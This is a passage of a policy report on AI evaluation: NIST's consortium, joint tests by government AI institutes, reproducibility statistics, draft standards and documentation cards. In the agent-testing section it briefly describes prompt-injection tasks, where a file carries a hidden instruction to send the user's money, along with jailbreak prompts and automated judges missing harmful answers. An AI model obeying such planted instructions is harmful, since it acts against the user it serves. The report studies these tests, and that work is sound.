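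A third possibility is software such as PySyft, which is covered by CAISI's agreement with OpenMined. It lets an evaluator send a calculation to the computer that holds the data and get back only the result. NIST hopes this will satisfy both the security needs of developers and data owners and the scientific standards of evaluators, and it mentions workforce and productivity uplift as possible subjects. For example, a company could let researchers calculate whether its staff work faster with AI without handing over anyone's records. However, an evaluator who never sees the data cannot notice a wrong answer key by reading it, so somebody with full access still has to check a sample.

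Tests in chemistry and biology would probably work best with a public design, private questions and a few vetted outsiders who are allowed to inspect everything and publish their conclusions. The restarted task group would be well suited to agree on a list of details that every study should disclose. But NIST restricts what members may say in public, so the list would help other researchers only if NIST published it.

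## Joint tests between government institutes

Since 2024, government testing institutes have run small joint tests to see whether they get the same results. Metrologists call this an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same thing by the same written protocol to learn how much the result depends on who measures it.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Suppose four laboratories measure the protein content of one well-mixed batch of flour, three times each. The figures are invented.

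| Laboratory | Readings (per cent protein) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 | 12.0 |
| B | 12.3, 12.4, 12.5 | 12.4 |
| C | 11.5, 11.6, 11.7 | 11.6 |
| D | 12.1, 12.2, 12.3 | 12.2 |

Repeatability is the agreement between results from the same laboratory, using the same method and equipment over a short time. It is good here, since each laboratory's readings have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different laboratories, and here it is much worse. Statisticians calculate it from two sources of variation:

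reproducibility variance = variance between laboratories + repeatability variance

The variance between laboratories is about 0.11 and the repeatability variance is 0.01, so the reproducibility standard deviation is √0.12, or about 0.35 points. Laboratory C could test the flour a hundred times without discovering that its results are too low. If a baker bought the flour with a certificate from laboratory B and sent a sample to C, C would report 0.8 points less protein than the certificate states, and the baker might blame the miller.

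Test results should be easier to compare between institutes for an AI model than for a physical material such as flour, because every institute can download an identical copy of the model if the developer publishes the weights. Any differences in the results then come from how the institutes test it. The standard errors that evaluators normally report don't include these differences, since they cover only the choice of questions and random variation between attempts.

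### The International Network and its three topics

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the first meeting's three topics were managing the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses) and assessing the risks of advanced AI.

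In the Network, one or two countries volunteer to lead a piece of work and the others contribute what they can, such as native speakers or a set of test questions. In the NIST AI Consortium, by contrast, NIST decides which task groups exist, and members sign a CRADA to join the consortium. The Network's approach lets it start quickly, but work on a topic continues only while some government wants to lead it.

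The members agreed in 2024 that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, but have published little on the topic since. They have completed three joint testing exercises and written a research agenda on synthetic content.

The members changed the Network's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the joint exercises well but the other two original topics less well.

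### The research agenda on synthetic content

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* has four priorities:

- testing and improving the safeguards that stop models from producing harmful material, such as sexual images of real people without their consent
- evaluating techniques that show where a picture or text came from
- studying how synthetic content spreads, how it affects public trust, and how people use the techniques for identifying it
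- finding new ways to support those techniques.

One of the agenda's examples is a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the words a model chooses. Existing text watermarks do not survive translation, so anyone could remove one by translating an essay into French and back. Other detectors look for signs of AI writing without a watermark, but early research suggests that they are more likely to flag English essays by non-native speakers.

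The Network lists every member except the United States among the agenda's nine supporters. The omission is odd because the United States pledged $3.8 million towards the research and chaired the meeting where the Network announced the agenda. The agenda refers to comments gathered at that meeting, so the Network must have finished the text later. The change of president in January 2025 is a plausible reason for the omission, but the Network gives no reason. The agenda does not bind its supporters.

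NIST put the funding for the agenda at more than $11 million. The pledges add up to that figure if the yearly Korean and Australian pledges are counted only once. The American share was to come through the aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025, so researchers may have received less than NIST announced.

### The pilot: one model, three institutes, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, on three public benchmarks. They knew that leading models had probably saturated two of the benchmarks, but this did not matter much because the aim was to compare procedures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores for the two benchmarks that all three institutes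 ran.

| Institute | School maths (GSM8K), first result | School maths, after correction | Reading (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | unchanged | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | unchanged | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the institutes' scores at first differed by up to 6.5 percentage points, although all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and read the transcripts together. The differences came from the program that extracted the model's final answer and from limits on the length of its reasoning. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of space before it gets to the answer. Singapore's correction changed the marks on about 83 of the 1,319 test questions.

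The British and American margins match the standard error for a test of 1,319 questions. A reader could not have told from them that another competent institute could get a result 6.5 points away.

In the reading benchmark, the model answers questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes), so an answer with perfect precision but 50 per cent recall scores 67 per cent. The 9.4-point gap between the American and British scores came from different prompts, not a mistake. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the British gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples. The American score is the better guide to what the model can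 do, and the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had given the model worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, and the Network concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

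In a formal interlaboratory comparison, laboratories usually hand in their results before they see anyone else's. In the pilot, the institutes debugged their code together, and Singapore corrected its score after comparing it with the others. Their final agreement to within 1.6 points on the maths benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be. Comparing scores also would not have revealed a mistake that all three institutes made. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance, which would help keep their results independent.

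### Ten languages and a judge that missed half the failures

The next exercise, published at a summit in Paris in February 2025, had two strands. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Singapore and Japan led the language strand, and Britain led the cybersecurity strand.

The language strand tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with downloadable weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its rules). Singapore ran all the tests. Another language model and native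 speakers at the institutes both judged whether each response was acceptable.

On average, human annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The annotators and the automated judge disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of cases), Telugu (15.0 per cent) and Mandarin (10.6 per cent). A common reason was that the model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the judge rated the response acceptable because of the warning.

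Japan's detailed figures show that a high agreement rate can be misleading. On one dataset, people judged 111 of the two models' 800 responses unacceptable. The automated judge missed more than half of these (59) but raised no false alarms, so it still agreed with people about acceptability 93 per cent of the time.

Translation also changed what the test measured. The Malay version of a prompt about forging handwriting used a word meaning "copy", which is much more innocent. The Canadian team, which worked on Cantonese, found that some requests for copyrighted text were harmless in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when the responses were similar. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to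 use.

Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. This small part of the exercise was the closest it came to an interlaboratory comparison. The Network does not appear to have published how far their scores were from Singapore's, so readers cannot tell how much of a gap between, say, Mandarin and English scores came from the language and how much from the set-up.

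In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea provided translations. The members analysed the results with Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and found that sharing a tool saved much of the time they had spent reconciling code in the pilot. But when a single institute runs every test, the results don't show how much they would differ between institutes.

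*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers outside the Network, cites the findings on gaps between the automated judge and human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

### Testing agents

The Network's third and largest exercise, published in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, tested AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part, although the cybersecurity strand used a version of a hacking benchmark from its own institute, CAISI.

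*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the fraud strand as 156 tasks for each model in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send someone the user's money. The tools were simulated. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

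The larger model behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one in 23 per cent. These rates were much lower than in the Paris exercise, but the models and tasks were different. The two automated judges disagreed with people more often than the single judge had in Paris. One disagreed in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

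Low ability can look like safety in these tests. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expects these agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Translation errors also caused failures, such as when a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up.

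The institutes' accounts of the exercise differ slightly. Canada's section gives the larger model's safe rate in English as 57.1 per cent, while France's gives 60 per cent for the same tests. The gap amounts to only four or five tasks, and may have arisen because the two teams differed in how they handled tasks that annotators could not classify.

In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models with downloadable weights on 119 hacking tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that these were the only three members to run that strand. They first used common settings, with ten attempts per task, and then each changed the prompt, the tools, the agent's token limit, or the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Chemists call this a ruggedness test.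 Before sending a protocol to other laboratories, they use it to find out which conditions the protocol must fix.

Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature hurt one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as E in their detailed results but as F in their summary.

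Faults in the test itself may have mattered more. A search of the logs found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or a failed internet connection, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file's name was "encrypt.py". That error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. A second institute using the same software would repeat such a fault, so the two institutes' results could match and still underestimate the model.

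Evaluating agents adds more steps at which institutes can differ. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from model to system to several agents working together adds sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also quotes Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research, who says it is hard to draw conclusions beyond a test's specific settings.

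### Agreed practices in 2026, but no new exercise

The Network does not seem to have published a joint test since. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a fourth exercise in November 2026 and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The Network had instead turned to writing down what its members agree on.

In February 2026 it published eight practices for automated evaluations, which the British institute summarised in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

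- Decide what the evaluation is for before designing it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Choose settings that suit the aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
- Check quality at the design stage and again in the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow.
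- Report uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The exercises support several of these practices. Following the practice on settings would have explained the gap in the pilot's reading scores, and the institutes found the mistake in the maths scores by reading transcripts. But the practices give no numbers for how many runs are enough or how far two institutes' scores may differ before somebody has to investigate. Members have also found their own advice hard to follow. After the Paris exercise, Vij and colleagues recommended repeating every test, but Singapore's strand of the next exercise again relied on a single run for its main results.

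The American account of the same agreement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), differs in emphasis. It states that the preliminary consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including its draft on automated benchmarks, and that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Nothing in the eight practices is distinctively American, so this emphasis probably matters more for how long the United States will stay involved than for the content.

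The Network also listed five questions to which it had no agreed answer: whether every evaluation should start from a risk model (a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm), what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, which information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models.

By July, members had published essays on three of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform, start with a light test, and run more thorough ones only if they find a signal. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as questions about chemical weapons. Singapore's discusses how to build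 realistic tests of whole systems. No essay yet covers the questions about risk models and templates. The Network completed its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July and plans to work on agents next.

### Could the institutes accept one another's results?

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test result without repeating the test. National measurement institutes have had such an arrangement for calibration certificates since 1999, and it depends on regular comparisons between laboratories, with published results. One hope for joint AI tests is that they will lead to a similar arrangement, so that a developer could go through one evaluation instead of ten and a small institute could rely on a larger one's work. The Network has not promised this, but at its launch it aimed to "harmonize approaches and minimize duplication of resources", which would be a first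 step towards mutual recognition.

The pilot is the best evidence for joint tests. Three institutes got different results, found the cause within weeks and ended up with similar ones. They have since agreed on common practices. If institutes can routinely resolve differences like this, they will have good reason to trust one another's ordinary benchmark scores.

However, three laboratories are too few to estimate reproducibility. The corrected maths scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, but the 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Chemists usually want at least eight laboratories for such a study. The number of tasks is also small. With 156 tasks, a safe rate of 46 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 8 points between two institutes' samples of tasks could easily be due to chance.

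Critics also object to the exercises' reliance on open models. The concern is sound, although the larger model in the fraud strand was closed. Recognition would be most valuable for unreleased models, which CAISI can test but most governments cannot. Kenya or Australia would have to accept an American result that they could not check, and comparisons on downloadable models would give them only indirect evidence that it was right.

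Another problem is that few members run the tests. Adan and colleagues examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. They found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote tasks for the agent exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Either way, an institute that has never run the test is poorly equipped to judge whether to accept another institute's result.

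The Network also has no authority to settle differences between its members. It did not need that authority for the maths scores, because the transcripts and the answer key showed who was right. The transcripts could not settle whether 73 or 83 is the right reading score, because that depends on whether the test is meant to describe ordinary use or the most a model can do. National measurement institutes can rely on an agreed unit and a chain of traceability, which AI testing lacks. The Network's members could still avoid such disputes by agreeing on the purpose, the prompt and the scoring rule before testing, and publishing any departures from them.

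Mutual recognition therefore looks realistic in the near future only for simple benchmarks with clear answers and fixed prompts, and a long way off for agents. To test the easier case cheaply, all ten Network members could run the same downloadable model three times on the same 500 questions and submit their scores before seeing anyone else's. The results would give the first usable figures for repeatability and reproducibility in AI testing, and Kenya and Canada would also get to run a model themselves.

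## Guidelines, zero drafts and standards

Other institutes can make little use of a test method until someone writes it down. Agencies, consortia and standards bodies publish documents about testing AI. Many of these documents look alike, with numbered sections and lists of recommended practices, but they differ in who has agreed to them and whether anyone has to follow them.

| Document | Who approves it | What force it has | Example |
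|---|---|---|---|
| Research finding | Its authors, often after review by other experts | None | NIST's report on the statistics of benchmark scores |
| Agency guideline | The agency that publishes it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | CAISI's draft practices for automated benchmarks |
| Zero draft | NIST | None, since a standards body may change or reject it | NIST's draft on documentation, July 2026 |
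| Formal standard | A recognised standards body, by consensus | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) uses the international definition of a standard, which is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus does not require unanimity. When ISO and IEC hold the main vote on a draft, at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 30 countries vote and 21 approve, the draft fails because the 9 negative votes are 30 per cent of the total. It would need 23 approvals to pass.

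A voluntary document can become binding through a contract, for example when a hospital requires the seller of a chatbot to test it as a certain standard describes. Legislators can also give standards legal weight. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements if its maker has followed the relevant European standards.

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, NIST's first zero draft, explain that "shall", a common word in standards, marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to conform. "Should" marks advice, and "may" gives permission. The word "shall" does not make a standard compulsory, because a company that does not claim to conform can ignore those requirements.

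### The zero draft on testing

NIST announced the zero drafts project in March 2025 because, it said, people wanted AI standards quickly, before everyone settled on different rules, and also wanted contributions from experts who rarely sit on standards committees. Doing both is hard because a committee with more kinds of expertise usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore planned to collect the contributions first and then give the committee a nearly complete text.

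The TEVV draft has to go through five stages.

1. NIST offered four topics and asked the public which mattered most. It chose testing and documentation. It set aside technical measures against the risks of synthetic content and a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems, but may return to them.
2. In July 2025 it published an outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), and took comments until 12 September.
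3. Commenters responded. Hugging Face, like TechNet, praised NIST for not prescribing methods, but objected that it had framed all evaluation as TEVV.
4. NIST turns the outline into a full text. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by the official who leads NIST's group on AI standards, lists four sources of advice: emails, listening sessions that outside organisations arrange, a working group on coordinating AI standards, and the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium has had a task group for the testing draft since May 2026.
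5. NIST submits the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States on the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it, and SC 42 decides whether to accept it as a project. Other countries can then rewrite it.

NIST is still at the fourth stage. In mid-August 2026 it listed the testing draft only as an outline, and it does not appear to have released a full text by early December, 21 months after the project began. NIST worked faster on the documentation draft, publishing an extended outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), in September 2025 and the full text ten months later. At that pace the testing draft would have appeared in May 2026, when NIST was just announcing the task group. NIST has not explained the delay, but testing is probably the harder subject, and the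 consortium was not due to resume work until August.

The task group may also understand its job differently from how the outline describes it. NIST says the group will provide "tools to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements". In the outline, however, NIST planned a general framework and moved all specific methods to an appendix, so a member who joined to build tools could be disappointed.

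After the hand-over, NIST no longer controls the text. In 2025 NIST expected to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor to a national delegation. A year later, Amironesei and Dunietz wrote that NIST expected to contribute heavily to the documentation standard, though still as one of many participants.

### How the draft fits with international standards

SC 42 already has documents on testing, including ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), which covers how to measure the performance of machine learning systems that sort things into categories. The committee has also been working on a series about testing AI systems, numbered 42119. NIST wants its framework to help people decide when to use such standards. For example, the housing office with the repair assistant could use the framework to work out that missed urgent requests matter most, then use TS 4213 to calculate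 and report how many the assistant misses.

NIST has tried to make the draft easy for SC 42 to accept. It modelled the structure on ISO/IEC 42001 and on a software testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, and took its definitions of verification and validation from the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards. It also wants to avoid some of the ways the AI field uses terms. For instance, AI developers use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with one another and with other fields.

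There is room for such a standard. Lane cites a 2024 NIST finding that relatively few of SC 42's projects had focused on measurement and none covered how to monitor and measure the societal effects of deployed AI systems. But a framework without methods would only partly address the lack of measurement standards, and other delegations could object that it overlaps with the 42119 series. NIST seems to have anticipated this objection, because it asked commenters how its approach would fit with existing international guidance.

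### What the outline would ask of a tester

NIST does not plan to prescribe any particular test, and the outline contains no pass marks. Testers' obligations would mostly concern planning, choosing methods and reporting.

NIST uses "testing" for one kind of evaluation, in which the tester measures a defined characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure. Putting 500 stored questions to the hospital's dosing chatbot is testing, while interviewing nurses about it is another kind of evaluation, and may be the better way to find out whether they trust the chatbot too much.

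For the hospital, the outline would mean roughly the following work.

1. It agrees on objectives with the people the chatbot affects, such as nurses and pharmacists.
2. It turns each objective into something it can assess. To find out whether nurses are satisfied, it could calculate how often they have to ask a question twice, or it could survey them. NIST points out that narrower measures can be more reliable but leave out part of what the evaluator wants to know.
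3. It decides what counts as part of the system. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to assess a system's security but examines only the model. Its findings would be wrong about the system, because they would leave out the infrastructure.
4. It gives the assessors enough time, money and independence, and chooses test cases that allow conclusions about other cases.
5. It reports what it could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, which conditions affected them and why it made its main choices.
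6. It evaluates the chatbot again when the system or its surroundings change, because results go out of date.

Some objectives will fail at the second step. NIST expects that testing methods may never fully settle heavily debated questions, including some about ethical behaviour. It also says that formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models.

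The work also requires knowledge that no single organisation has. A developer understands its model but may not know that a hospital is using it, and the hospital's staff know their wards but not the model. A seller needs only a written specification to verify the chatbot, but validating it requires knowledge of the particular hospital. A developer's announcement that it has validated a model for healthcare should therefore not satisfy a hospital.

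NIST promises guidance for organisations with different budgets, which a small clinic would need. The drawback is that two sellers could both conform to the standard even if one tested its system on 50 questions and the other on 5,000. Buyers would have to read the reports to see the difference, so the standard's value depends a lot on how good the documentation is.

### Documentation cards

A documentation card is a short record with fixed headings, similar in purpose to a nutrition label. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in a 2019 paper, and many developers now publish similar cards. The consortium's AI Documentation Cards Task Group is to provide templates for four kinds of card.

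| Card | What it describes | What the hospital could learn from it | Public template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Data for training or evaluating AI | Whether the test questions include any about children | NIST draft, July 2026 |
| Model | The trained component alone | What the developer designed it for | NIST draft, July 2026 |
| System | The model with its filters, databases and interface | How the chatbot uses the dosing tables | None found |
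| Test | One evaluation and its result | How the seller arrived at 94 per cent | None found |

The draft by Amironesei and Dunietz was the first document in the zero drafts pilot, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision might be the final one. The task group does not appear to have published any templates of its own.

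The draft's model template has eight main headings: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Identifying details are compulsory, governance is recommended, and the other six, including evaluation, are optional. A developer could therefore publish a card with no test results and still conform to the template.

NIST allows stricter versions of its basic template, called profiles. Anyone may write a profile for an industry, a region or a level of risk. A profile can add headings or make optional ones compulsory, but it cannot relax the basic template. For example, under NIST's default profile for datasets, if a dataset has a defined purpose, the provider has to report how it checked that the data suit that purpose. The provider also has to include a risk analysis if somebody has publicly traced harm to the dataset or a similar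 one. A company that claims conformity has to state whether it means the basic template or a particular profile, which matters to buyers because a profile can require more.

This flexibility suits industry. In the US Chamber of Commerce's comments on the 2025 outline, Richards (2025) wanted American AI standards to be "grounded in operational realities". The flexibility could also suit hospitals if a hospital association wrote a profile requiring separate error rates for adults and children. The consortium would be a sensible place to write such a profile because its members include hospitals and developers.

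The draft has two gaps that matter to buyers. First, Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters, so the card would not cover the filters that check the model's answers, or the dosing tables. They left whole systems for later because they consider documentation at that level less mature, although the task group's remit includes it. Second, the draft does not explicitly require accuracy. It says that cards "should" contain factual, evidence-based information, which is advice under its own conventions, while the rules about which headings must appear use "shall". An inaccurate card might still break the rule that each entry must match its heading, but an explicit requirement would be better.

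Public cards also have to omit some information, because details about training data can expose people's private information and evaluation results can help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz expect organisations to give customers and regulators fuller documentation than the public gets, so a hospital should ask the seller for more than the public card.

#### A sample card for a test

The test and figures in this card are fictional. The headings follow the points that NIST wants testers to report.

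| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Dosing questions, version 2, run on 3 November 2026 |
| System | Ward chatbot 3.1 with the hospital's dosing tables and no web access |
| Purpose | To find out how often the chatbot gives the right dose |
| Cases | A random sample of 500 questions from the pharmacy's 2025 records, including 40 about children |
| Method | One attempt per question with a fixed prompt; a program compares the dose with the table, and a pharmacist checks 50 of the program's marks |
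| Result | 470 of 500 correct (94 per cent, ±2 points) |
| Result for children | 33 of 40 correct (83 per cent, ±12 points) |
| Not measured | Misspelt questions; whether nurses notice wrong answers |
| Who did what | The hospital drew the sample and the seller ran the test |
| Repeat | After any change to the model, prompt or tables, and at least every six months |

If the hospital saw only the 94 per cent figure, it might put the chatbot on every ward. A pharmacist who reads the card will notice that the chatbot got about one in six doses for children wrong, and that 40 questions are too few for a precise figure. The hospital could keep the chatbot off the children's ward until the seller has tested it on several hundred more questions. Sellers have little reason to volunteer the line about children, so somebody has to require it.

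### What counts as the consortium's output

NIST has published many documents about AI testing since the consortium began, but for most of them there is no public evidence that the consortium produced them. The table sorts the known candidates by how strong the evidence is.

| Evidence | Output | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Members presented the work as theirs | Voluntary template for reporting on generative AI risks (2024) | A sentence in NIST's account of a meeting |
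| Members presented the work as theirs | Findings on testing for chemical and biological misuse, and on safeguards (2024) | Two short entries in the same account |
| Members discussed or commented on it | Two classifications of the tools that AI agents use (2025) | NIST's summary of the workshop discussion |
| Members commented on it | Ten practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation (2026) | The name of the task group, but not its comments |
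| NIST lists the consortium as a source of advice | The zero drafts on documentation and testing | One slide |
| NIST published it in the same years | Guidelines on misuse, automated benchmarks and uplift studies; the TEVV-Athlon | No known role for the consortium |

The evidence of consortium authorship is strongest for the template from the AISIC period. According to NIST, members at the December 2024 meeting presented findings on how organisations could use the template to share data and analysis about managing risks. NIST does not appear to have published it, so outsiders cannot use it or judge its quality.

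ExecutiveGov reported that Task Group 8 gave feedback on the incident practices. This is good evidence that the group took part, but weak evidence that it changed anything.

NIST's draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models are a borderline case of consortium work. In January 2025 NIST credited more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society whose comments helped improve the second draft. Some of them very likely worked for consortium members, but they were responding to a public request for comments, which they could have done without the consortium. The same caution applies to crediting the consortium with later documents, such as NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift studies.

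Asking what would have been different without the consortium is more useful than counting its documents. NIST does not appear to have published any member-written documents under the consortium's name, and a count of everything that members might have influenced would include nearly all of NIST's work on AI testing. To judge the consortium's effect on the incident practices, an outsider would need the draft that the group received and the comments it sent back, or at least a short account of what changed.

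The answer matters to members because they pay for their own participation. If each of 280 organisations gave two hours a month, the total would be 6,720 hours a year, or about four people's full-time work. A manager can justify that time much more easily with a published template than with a discussion. But NIST limits what members may say in public, so an organisation that wrote most of a template could not announce it.

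MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a separate community of interest on incident management, with workshops and practice exercises that could inform future publications. The community would discuss some of the same problems as Task Group 8, and NIST could take advice from both, so credit will probably become harder to assign.

### Meetings, goals and results out of public view

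The main criticism of the consortium, made by FedScoop at the relaunch, is that NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The article contains no reply from NIST.

NIST's account of the December 2024 meeting is a partial answer, but it is short, and the meeting's date is doubtful. NIST gives 7 December, a Saturday. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), an announcement from a member company, gives 3 December, a Tuesday, and describes the event as open only to members. NIST also said then that it expected to take applications from new members in 2025, but it did not invite them until May 2026.

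NIST has done most to answer the part of the criticism about goals, by publishing the six task groups' remits in May. The July FAQ is less helpful. It includes a question about how the consortium's work relates to NIST's other AI research, which would have been the natural place to explain who writes what. NIST's answer repeats the consortium's mission and doesn't mention any other research.

NIST's best defence is the zero drafts project, which is more open than the consortium that advises it. Anyone can read the drafts, comment on them or offer to host a listening session, and NIST puts written comments on the public record. It does not seem to do the same for advice it receives through the consortium. A company that wanted to weaken a draft without attracting attention would therefore have a reason to go through the consortium instead of emailing a comment. There is no evidence that any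 company has done this, but NIST could remove the suspicion by putting the consortium's advice on the public record too.

Amironesei and Dunietz say that NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the final documentation draft. NIST could start there with a paragraph naming the task groups it consulted and the main changes they caused, which would reveal no member's trade secrets.

The process becomes less open after the hand-over. SC 42's working documents circulate among national delegations. ISO and IEC sell most of their finished standards, so a small clinic that commented on a free zero draft might have to pay to read the resulting standard.

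### Whether to write standards early or late

Advocates of setting standards quickly argue that without a shared method, each buyer has to improvise. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 100 hours designing a test for dosing chatbots, that would take 100,000 hours in total, and nobody could compare the results. Small hospitals would probably not test at all. NIST reports that stakeholders also feared fragmentation, with countries and industries adopting conflicting rules. Once companies have paid to follow one set of rules, they will resist changing to another.

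The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which methods are good. If a standards body had made the school maths benchmark GSM8K compulsory in 2023, developers would still have to run it, although leading models had probably saturated it by the end of 2024. A shared mistake is also worse than scattered ones. If 1,000 hospitals improvise their own tests, some will notice a problem that others missed, but if they all use the same flawed test, they are likely to overlook the same dangerous failure. The test's status as a standard may also discourage them from looking for it.

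Neither side can choose the timing very precisely. A typical international standard takes about three years from proposal to publication, so a committee that waits for methods to mature before starting will publish several years after they have matured. If NIST handed over the testing draft in mid-2027 and its early work saved the committee a year, the standard would appear in mid-2029, four years after the outline. Lane expects AI standards to often lag behind deployment, especially for generative AI.

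NIST has tried to satisfy both sides by standardising the parts that change slowly. Definitions of verification and validation have been fairly stable for decades, and a buyer will want to know how many test cases were used whatever the test is. Specific methods are less stable, so NIST confined them to an appendix. This compromise leaves the original problem largely unsolved, because two sellers could both follow the framework and still report scores of 94 and 91 per cent from tests that nobody can compare.

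Standards bodies can publish methods without fixing them for long. ISO and IEC can issue a technical specification, like TS 4213, for a subject that is still developing, and they review it sooner than a full standard. Profiles are similarly easy to revise, since a hospital association could replace its profile every year without reopening the basic template. The most sensible order is probably to standardise reporting now, publish methods as short-lived specifications, and turn a method into a full standard only after several laboratories have obtained similar results with it.

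### Testing whether standards work

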